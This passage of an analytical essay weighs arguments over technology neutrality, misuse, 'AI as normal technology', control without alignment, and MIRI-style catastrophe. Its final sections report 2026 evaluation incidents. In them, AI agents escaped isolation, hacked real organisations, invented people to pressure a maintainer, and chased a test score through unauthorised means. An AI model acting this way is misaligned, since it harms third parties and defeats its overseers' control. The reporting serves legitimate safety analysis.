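Overfishing counts against strict neutrality, but it is a structural harm, not misuse. Morrow briefly sketches an extension of his model that applies better to misuse. Most people have some aversion to acting wrongly, which he represents as a penalty. Let *b* be what a person would gain from a wrongful act, *c* the effort and risk involved, and *m* the penalty from their conscience. In this model, the person commits the act if *b* − *c* > *m*.

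Suppose that *b* is 10, *c* is 7 and *m* is 5. The net gain is 3, which is less than 5, so the person refrains. If a new tool reduces *c* to 2, the net gain rises to 8 and the person goes ahead, though their conscience hasn't changed. A safeguard that raised *c* back to 7 would prevent the act without making anyone more virtuous, but it would not stop a person whose *b* is 100. The effect of design on misuse therefore depends on how many people are close to the threshold, which we can learn only from evidence.

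### Domestic gas and suicide

One test of this claim comes from suicide in Britain. In the early 1960s, the gas piped into British homes contained carbon monoxide and was a common means of suicide. Suppliers then removed the carbon monoxide in stages. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, a drop of about 35%. Suicides kept rising in most other European countries over the same period.

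Suicide is not misuse in the usual sense, and a person in despair is very different from a criminal. But the claim that misuse is a human problem often assumes that people who are determined to do something will find another way, and in this case most seem not to have done so.

The change affected the whole country, so there was no control group and other causes could have produced the fall. In *The coal gas story*, Norman Kreitman (1976) examined several of them for 1960 to 1971. Deaths from domestic gas fell in every age and sex group, in Scotland as well as in England and Wales, and the timing matched the fall in carbon monoxide. Kreitman thought better psychiatric services were unlikely to explain the decline. They should also have reduced suicides by other means, which generally rose.

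Economic conditions don't explain the fall either. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that the suicide rate fell between 1962 and 1971 even though unemployment rose, contrary to earlier British experience. When they left out deaths from domestic gas, suicide and unemployment rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.88 for 1955 to 1980. This suggests that the suicide rate fell because the gas had changed, not because the pressures on people had eased.

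Scotland and the Netherlands fit this explanation less well, because the change of gas seemed to have less effect on total suicides there. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) concluded that a coincidental rise in suicides by other methods had hidden the benefit. They may be right, but it is hard to tell such a rise from one caused by people switching methods. The evidence that safer gas saved lives is strong, but the exact number is less certain.

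### Immobilisers and car theft

The evidence on car theft comes from a better research design and concerns people who were breaking the law. An electronic immobiliser prevents an engine from starting without the right key. The European Union made the device compulsory in all new cars from 1998, and *The Engine Immobilizer* (Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard, 2013) uses this requirement to measure the device's effect.

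Under the EU rule, whether a car had an immobiliser depended much more on when the manufacturer built it than on the owner's choice. If buyers had chosen for themselves, cautious owners might have been more likely to have immobilisers, and their cars might have been safer from theft anyway. Van Ours and Vollaard compared cars by model and year of manufacture, using Dutch data for 1995 to 2008. A general fall in crime should have affected older and newer cars alike, so it could not easily explain a difference between them. Newer cars may also have had better locks, which is harder to rule out as an explanation.

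Thieves might also have switched to older cars without immobilisers, which would only have moved the crime to other victims. The researchers therefore included thefts of unprotected cars in their estimate. They estimated an overall reduction in car theft of 50% in their working paper and 40% in the published article (2016). In the article, they also calculated that preventing one theft required fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, a total of €1,700.

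The estimate covers thieves who switched to other cars but would miss any who took up burglary instead. A new method of theft also challenged this advantage. Auto Express, in *What is an immobiliser and does my car have one?*, describes how keyless entry led to "relay theft", in which thieves pick up the signal from a car's key and rebroadcast it, so the car's electronics respond as if the key were there.

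The new gas and the immobiliser both greatly reduced the harm without making people kinder or happier. These cases establish that design can reduce deliberate harm, but not that it usually does, because they are well-known successes and other safety measures may have achieved nothing. Both measures also reached nearly everyone and were hard for an ordinary person to undo. Whether safeguards in AI models can be as widespread and as hard to undo is a separate question, and some researchers deny that safety is a property of a model at all.

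### When maker and user both contribute

Pitt's worry about people evading responsibility is reasonable. A fraudster who cheats pensioners using an AI system should not be able to blame the software. But Miller points out that makers can also use the claim of neutrality as an excuse. Arms dealers say they only supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at the Nuremberg trials as concerned with technical matters, not politics. He later wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work, which they could pursue without scruples because technology seemed morally neutral.

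Holding the user responsible doesn't have to make the maker less responsible. Both excuses rest on the assumption that it does, as if there were a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. If a landlord ignores a broken lock and someone burgles the flat, the burglar is fully to blame for the burglary and the landlord is still to blame for not fixing the lock. Heyndels similarly argues that calling a technology value-laden doesn't shift responsibility from people to machines. It reminds designers of their own responsibility, which can include harms they didn't intend if they should have known better.

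Morrow is cautious about how much to expect from makers, and says that rejecting neutrality doesn't by itself justify holding inventors liable. Less than a decade after the Wright brothers' first flight, Italy was using aeroplanes to kill people in a war with the Ottoman Empire, but few people blame the early aviators. If society punished inventors for abuses they could not foresee, many would stop inventing useful things.

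On the other hand, Morrow suspects that makers can often predict which of several designs will do the least harm, given how people actually behave. His example is a website about politicians' records. If it is difficult to use, well-funded interest groups will still use it but most voters won't, which gives the groups an advantage.

A sensible standard might hold makers responsible for misuse they could foresee and could have reduced at a reasonable cost without spoiling the product for other users. By this standard, a carmaker who left out immobilisers would have had a poor excuse even before the law required them, because many cars are worth far more than €1,700. The maker of a kitchen knife is much less responsible for its misuse, since a knife too blunt to hurt anyone would be useless in a kitchen. AI companies can easily foresee fraud, so their responsibility depends on how much a safeguard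 would reduce fraud and how often it would obstruct honest users. A company that releases an open-weight model cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so its decisions before release matter more.

### What is left of the claim

The claim that "no technical work can remove misuse" is true if it means that no design will eliminate misuse, because some people who intend harm will be persistent enough to get past any safeguard. But if it means that technical work cannot reduce misuse, the evidence on car theft contradicts it. The immobiliser prevented thefts, even if Pitt is right that objects contain no values.

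Law can work through design, so it is a mistake to conclude that remedies belong in law and institutions instead of in design. The immobiliser rule was a law, and it reduced theft by making manufacturers change their cars. Design is still not enough on its own. Someone has to require good safeguards where the market doesn't supply them, update them when criminals adapt, and catch the people who get round them anyway. This is a good objection to expecting aligned models to end misuse on their own, but it gives no reason to abandon the technical work.

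Even the modest claim covers only harm that begins with a person misusing the technology. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of autonomous weapons, which can kill people by themselves.

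## The view that AI is a normal technology society can adapt to

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that technical work on AI models will never end misuse. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. But they are fairly hopeful. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. Nobody aligned those technologies with human values either, but on this view societies made them tolerable through rules, defences and adoption slow enough for people to learn from mistakes.

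Although Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they expect it to transform economies over several decades, and they worry about inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They think that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the possibility of machines taking over.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the historical argument's claims about past technologies, but they reject the assumption that people needed those technologies to be aligned. If fuses, wiring codes and inspectors made electricity safe enough, a failure to align AI completely need not be a disaster.

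### Slow adoption and the rules that come with it

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. Electric generators had almost no visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from simply installing electric power, but saw large gains once they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

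Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators make them more so.

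Competition could push companies to skip these precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have long competed by cutting corners on safety and that governments know how to stop this, as they did with steamboats, mines and meatpacking. They also compare self-driving car companies. Waymo, which reportedly had the most careful culture, leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a person in 2018. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers so few companies, but the lost licence suggests that carelessness contributed to Cruise's failure.

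They admit that social media turned out differently. After a car crash, investigators can usually say whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Tracing a social harm to a recommendation algorithm is much harder, so customers and regulators put less pressure on the companies. Some uses of AI will resemble cars and others will resemble social media, so the argument from past regulation supports optimism only about the first group.

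Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse. In a 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker does not need to reorganise a factory or persuade a hospital board before causing harm. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and on how well societies prepare.

### Selection and liability

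Muldoon makes a related point in *Problems in AI alignment*, asking why Wikipedia has an article on AI alignment but none on "pharmaceutical alignment". People want medicines to serve human goals and ethical principles, but they don't expect chemists to achieve this alone. Patients, doctors, insurers and regulators all influence which drugs succeed, a process Muldoon calls "selection" by analogy with evolution. Muldoon accepts that the technical problems of AI alignment matter, but argues that what happens outside the laboratory matters much more.

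The comparison usefully corrects the idea that a model's training settles its effects on society, but it is less reassuring as a prediction. Society eventually selected against Purdue's marketing of OxyContin, but only after most of the damage was done. Selection works as well as it does for medicines partly because regulators require evidence from clinical trials before a company may sell a drug. Most AI models have never undergone a comparable test.

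Courts are another part of selection. In *The Alignment Mistake*, Slee (2025) draws on a talk by the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who described law as a way of sorting things into a few categories, two of which cover harm. Under negligence, a court asks whether someone took proper care, so a driver who did nothing wrong may not be liable for a crash. Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm however careful they were, as with making explosives. Brennan-Marquez thought that a self-driving car, like nearly every technological system, would have to fall into one of these two categories.

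Slee fears that "alignment" will become a new category that lets AI companies ignore what courts have already learned. He thinks social media companies did this when they grouped journalism, advertising, gossip and pornography together as "content" and so escaped many of the rules for each. His warning about law is fair, but it doesn't solve the engineering problem. Even though a court can hold a carmaker liable for faulty brakes, someone still has to work out how to make brakes that don't fail.

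Liability also depends on identifying who caused the harm and on whether they can pay. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list uncertainty about causation and the risk of discouraging useful development among its limits.

### Defences outside the model

On this view, most defences should sit outside the model because a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords might ask an AI model to summarise some public profiles and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. Marketing departments make the same requests every day. The harm comes from how the criminal combines them, and the model may have no information about that.

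A model could judge requests better if it knew more about its users, for example from their messages and search history. But then anyone who broke into the system could steal all of that information at once. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work against fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. They still see some value in alignment, since it has reduced harmful and biased answers and can deter casual wrongdoers.

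They take a similar approach to systems that misbehave without a malicious user. Approving every action by hand would waste most of the benefit of automation, and people would soon approve things without looking. Many ordinary engineering methods fall between that and trusting the model. An operator can give a system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and install a cut-out that halts it when it crosses a preset limit. They use "control without alignment" to mean limiting what a system can do so that safety depends less on what it is trying to do.

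### Why they prefer resilience to restricting access

Governments could try to keep powerful AI in few hands by licensing developers, controlling exports or banning open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and reject most of it in favour of resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Restriction works best when a dangerous technology needs something scarce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which made controls on them at least partly enforceable. AI has no such physical bottleneck, according to the 2026 sequel, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. A restriction may therefore bring only a short delay. To prolong it, governments would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps requiring approval for every new model, limiting what researchers may publish, or even controlling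 where they may travel.

Restriction may also create weaknesses. If thousands of services depend on two or three permitted models, a flaw in one model exposes every service that uses it. Defenders may lose access to tools that would help them find faults in their own systems, while determined attackers ignore the licensing rules. And if someone leaks a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on restriction will have few other defences.

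Resilience works regardless of what causes the harm. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials, whether a buyer learned about pathogens from an AI model or a textbook. Hospitals, schools and power companies can use AI to look for weaknesses in their own security. Narayanan and Kapoor think the history of computer worms, encryption and security tools supports resilience.

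The sequel also offers a way to judge how drastic a restriction is. It answers the journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) considers whether AI is normal. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, Thompson accepts their view of AI's slow effect on jobs but thinks its risks justify "extraordinary" government action. They give three marks of such action:

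- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harms that people expect rather than harms that have occurred or that someone has demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

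A measure doesn't need all three marks to count as extraordinary, but each one it has raises the standard of justification it should meet. The European rule on car immobilisers had only one. It imposed a cost on carmakers, who were not stealing cars, but the thefts were real and the rule was an ordinary law. Licensing every open-weight model before release would have at least two.

But drug approval has these marks too, since it makes honest companies prove that a medicine is safe before it has hurt anyone, and most people regard it as normal. The marks help show how a restriction limits liberty, but they can't show that the limit is excessive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted.

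The weakest part of the case is its reliance on governments to build resilience. The sequel acknowledges that this requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, that the United States federal government isn't good at this, and that its record so far is "underwhelming". Restricting a few companies is much easier to organise. A fair comparison would therefore set imperfect restrictions against the resilience that governments are likely to deliver. Even a delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders used it, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that testing models before release might give defenders time to prepare.

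### What a laboratory trial found

Biological weapons are a hard test for this view because a single successful attack could kill so many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill as well as information. If they are right, a model that gives excellent answers might still add little to the danger.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this argument in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing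 a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

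Nine successes are too few to support a confident conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few people finishing, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. By that estimate, if 10% of novices could manage a task alone, about 14% could with AI, and possibly as many as 26%. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before failing, so more time might have widened the gap.

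The trial is decent evidence that a lack of practical skill held novices back in mid-2025. It does not show whether obtaining materials would also hold them back, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

Anthropic has pointed to a different danger with a newer model. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, which is a different kind of evidence from a randomised trial.

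The two findings are compatible. A novice with expert advice still lacks laboratory skills, but a well-resourced group can hire trained staff and buy equipment, and the expert advice a model can give may be what it lacks. Bottlenecks outside the model therefore protect us less against these groups, which are the most capable of causing a catastrophe, than against amateurs. Screening DNA orders would still help against such groups, but the statement weakens the case for making the model's own safeguards a secondary defence, at least in biology.

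### The dispute over speed

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor was *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in mid-2025 by the AI Futures Project. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. The reply argues that the speed of adoption depends on the most aggressive users rather than the most cautious ones. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones today. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group argues that AI spreads this way because it is so general and people can consult it as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

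In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new feature available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

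This answer works well for doctors but less well for AI companies, governments and armed forces, which are the adopters that matter most in the AI Futures Project's argument. AI companies face few regulatory obstacles to using their own models, and if those models made research much faster, slow adoption by hospitals would not hold the companies back. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves military AI out of its analysis.

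Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even AI systems that improve themselves would face limits that better software alone cannot remove, such as the need for real-world experiments, safety testing and legal permission. They concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves in this way.

### The dispute over control without alignment

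The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and access limits are useful while AI systems are roughly as capable as people, but objects that these methods would fail against a system far more capable than its overseers. To illustrate this, it borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad and everyone else. A strong password will probably protect you from everyone else, but it is useless against Mossad, which has other ways to get what it wants.

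Intelligence agencies understand this, so they try to make sure their own staff are loyal as well as locking their files. The AI Futures Project compares alignment to checking loyalty. It adds that using AI for defence only works if the defending systems are themselves aligned. If both sides' systems have their own goals, they might make a deal at the expense of the people they were supposed to protect.

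Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer point by point, because they thought the two sides were talking past each other. In their guide, they maintain that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argue, mostly in the original essay, that organisations don't give important powers to untested systems, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more responsible job. They add that developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

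The argument about testing is persuasive for faults that show up early, but weaker for a system that behaves well because it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. Their example of the sepsis tool shows that a fault can survive testing even when no deception is involved. Hospitals could discover that fault and stop using the tool, as adaptation requires. The disagreement is about whether people would always be able to do the same with a more capable system.

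The two sides are closer on policy. They published a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and the AI Futures Project had already described its opponents as perhaps 75% allies. Both sides want AI companies to be more open about their systems and to report incidents, and they want legal protection for whistleblowers.

Releasing open-weight models is harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour it because it spreads power and helps defenders, but they admit that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed. They advise governments to be ready to change course if the evidence changes, but reversing a release would be difficult once people had downloaded the models.

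## The view that AI differs because it can act on its own

Narayanan and Kapoor advise changing course when the evidence changes, which works only if people are still able to. Some critics of comparing AI with electricity and the internet doubt that they will be, while others reject the comparison for a more hopeful reason. Both groups start from the observation that an AI system, unlike a bridge or a gun, can work out for itself how to do a task.

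### Richer values than a bridge can hold

Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi give the hopeful version of this view in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They find much continuity between AI and older technologies, which also caused injustice and unintended harm. Like Morrow, they reject the idea that technology is neutral. But they think AI differs because it can be hard to explain why a trained model made a particular decision, and because those decisions are more meaningful than anything earlier machines did.

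They explain the second difference with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A hammer cannot respond to its surroundings. A switch that turns on or off in response to its environment, like the one in a thermostat, has one "degree of freedom". A large network of switches has an enormous number of degrees of freedom, and a system that learns can also change how it responds to each circumstance. This is why AI systems sometimes find solutions, or ways of failing, that surprise their designers.

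The same freedom lets designers give an AI system a richer set of values. Spikes on a bench keep everyone from lying down, including someone who has just fainted, but a self-driving car can weigh one danger against another in an emergency. Gabriel and Ghazavi think we can even ask whether an AI system has a lasting disposition to be compassionate, which depends on what it would do in many different circumstances. With an ordinary car, we could ask at most whether its designers were considerate.

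This partly answers Pitt, who challenged his readers to find a value by examining an object. Although a disposition isn't visible in a computer chip either, people can put an AI system in varied situations and watch what it does. For example, they can test whether a model refuses to help with harmful requests.

If earlier technologies could not hold values of this kind, their failures are weaker evidence about whether AI can. However, a system that can hold good values can also hold bad ones, and Gabriel and Ghazavi say that greater intelligence and scope for action make control harder. They don't predict that alignment will succeed. Social media also complicates the contrast between AI and earlier technologies, because its recommendation algorithms already learned from their users.

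### The argument that there may be no second try

*AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the pessimistic version of this view. It is about AI systems far more intelligent than people and relies on two claims about goals. The first, orthogonality, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a highly intelligent system would not automatically be kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for similar intermediate steps, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to interfere. A system might therefore try to take control of people even if no one gave it that goal and it had no hostility toward them.

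The most important part of the argument is that a mistake with AI could leave nobody alive to learn from it. British suppliers made domestic gas safer after many people had died from it, and everyone else then benefited. MIRI argues that an unaligned system above a certain level of ability would kill everyone, so developers would have to succeed on the "first critical try".

Being able to try again after a failure can make success much more likely. Suppose each attempt to align a system has a 10% chance of success and people learn nothing from their failures. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the first failure is fatal, the chance is 10%. In practice people do learn from failures, so the real advantage is larger.

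MIRI accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but doubts that the lessons will carry over. Developers have to train a system while its mistakes are survivable, and its good behaviour must persist once they are not. Some problems may return after a first fix, and others may appear only at high levels of ability. For example, a system can deceive its developers only once it is clever enough. MIRI guesses that about half of the problems would first appear after deception does. Researchers could try to provoke these later problems early, but they would have to predict what the problems are.

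Caution by one company would not remove the danger, because the essay expects five others to reach the same capability within two years.

The essay claims that people are not on course to meet even a very low standard for alignment in time. The author would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This claim is narrower than "alignment cannot be achieved". The essay says that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

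The step from great intelligence to killing everyone is the most doubtful. It assumes that a system could invent lethal new technology quickly and without anyone stopping it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world experiments to slow such a system down. If they are right, failures might become more serious gradually, with no single critical try. MIRI's essay points out that the program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, which is a good reason not to assume that progress stops at the human level. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for laboratory results.

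### Whether tests can show what a model has learned

In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that developers have no way to check whether a model has learned the values they intended. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can face an unlimited variety of situations, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them. For example, no model has ever had real power over humanity, so researchers have never tested how one would use it.

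Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything a researcher could observe before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date. Arvan thinks giving the model better goals would not help, because it could learn a bad interpretation of "what's best for humanity" that also fits all the evidence so far.

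Probability theory helps to show how much of this is right. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the model learned the honest rule, *T* the hypothesis that it learned the treacherous one, and *D* the test results. Bayes' theorem gives

P(*H* | *D*) / P(*T* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *H*) / P(*D* | *T*)] × [P(*H*) / P(*T*)].

Both rules predict the same test results, so the ratio in the first pair of brackets is 1 and the tests leave the odds unchanged. Someone who thought the honest rule was a thousand times more likely before testing should still think so afterwards, and someone who thought the two rules were equally likely should be no more confident in the honest one after a million clean tests.

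So behavioural tests alone cannot prove that a model is honest. But Arvan goes further and says that safe, aligned models "can never be achieved". This doesn't follow, because a model could be aligned without anyone being able to prove it.

The argument would also seem to rule out trusting people. An accountant who has been honest for 20 years has behaved exactly like one who is waiting for a large enough sum to steal. Her employer cannot test her against every temptation but still trusts her, based on general knowledge of what people are like. In terms of the formula, that knowledge gives the employer good reason to start with favourable odds.

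Arvan partly accepts this comparison. He says society can make AI behave adequately only the way it does with people, through police, armed forces and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. This is much less drastic than calling alignment impossible, and fairly close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Still, there are reasons to trust a model less than the accountant. We understand human motives partly because we share them, while developers have only a few years' experience with models like these. The police are also powerful enough to arrest the accountant, but they might not be powerful enough to stop a very capable AI system. A model might also follow the treacherous rule, because if it had a bad goal and understood its position, it would have a reason to behave well until it could get away with something worse.

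Evidence from inside a model might help, because a model that is waiting for an opportunity must have some way of recognising it. Arvan objects that researchers can examine only a small part of what a model might do. That makes inspection fallible, as it is with people, but it can still make a conclusion about the model more or less likely.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, this debate was mostly about imagined systems. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating computers themselves, broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

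The largest case began in July during tests of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had intended many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to message each other, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

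METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Most agents already had the answer but believed that the scoring program would reject it unless they appeared to have found it properly. They had misunderstood OpenAI's scoring, so the effort did not improve their scores.

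OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

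In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

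The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such behaviour much more often in a single exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

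In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

More reports followed in September. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an agent that got into restricted files on a health statistics website, though investigators found no patient records among them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that exceeded their instructions while gathering and distributing information. One found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

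### How much the test conditions explain

A common reply is that people caused these incidents by setting up the tests badly. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the developers had staged a publicity stunt. That suspicion does not fit the British case very well, because AISI has no model to sell.

The complaint about the tests is more serious, because in all three main cases testers had told the agents to hack something and had switched off at least some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it normally puts around its models could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than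 a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). A defender of technology neutrality could add that Morrow's argument already covers harm that results from a user's ignorance.

But the test conditions explain the agents' opportunities better than their behaviour. Anthropic's three models began with the same false belief and behaved differently as evidence against it appeared. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this did not lead it to stop the attack. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents in different scenarios are not a controlled comparison, but the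 incidents suggest that the model matters as well as the people using it.

The other two cases are harder to blame on the tests. A faulty prompt led some of AISI's agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its limits, but agents also broke the limits when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI's agents defeated the isolation meant to contain them. CyberScoop reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

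None of this shows that the agents had goals of their own. Anthropic found no evidence that a model was pursuing one, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack on his company said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". People set the goal, and the agents chose harmful ways to reach it. OpenAI compares this with the agent that circled for points in CoastRunners. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior" in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

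The pessimists can find some support in what happened on the message board, where some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is a modest example of instrumental convergence in systems much weaker than the ones MIRI has in mind.

People who are hopeful about alignment can point to other agents on the same board. Some read the messages, judged the activity unethical and left, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Ordinary tools cannot refuse a harmful use. But a different agent, which had recognised that it should not attack a real company, went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". The agents had values in some form, but these were too weak to control their behaviour reliably.

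### Whether developers are learning from their mistakes

Developers survived these failures and had a chance to correct them, which is how people made earlier technologies safer. Some corrections were quick. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had identified all three incidents by the following day. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert.

OpenAI paused some of its training and began requiring software to monitor the reasoning that its most capable models write out during training and tests that involve tools. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

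Outside evaluators also gained more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, which would avoid the conflict of interest O'Reilly found among executives.

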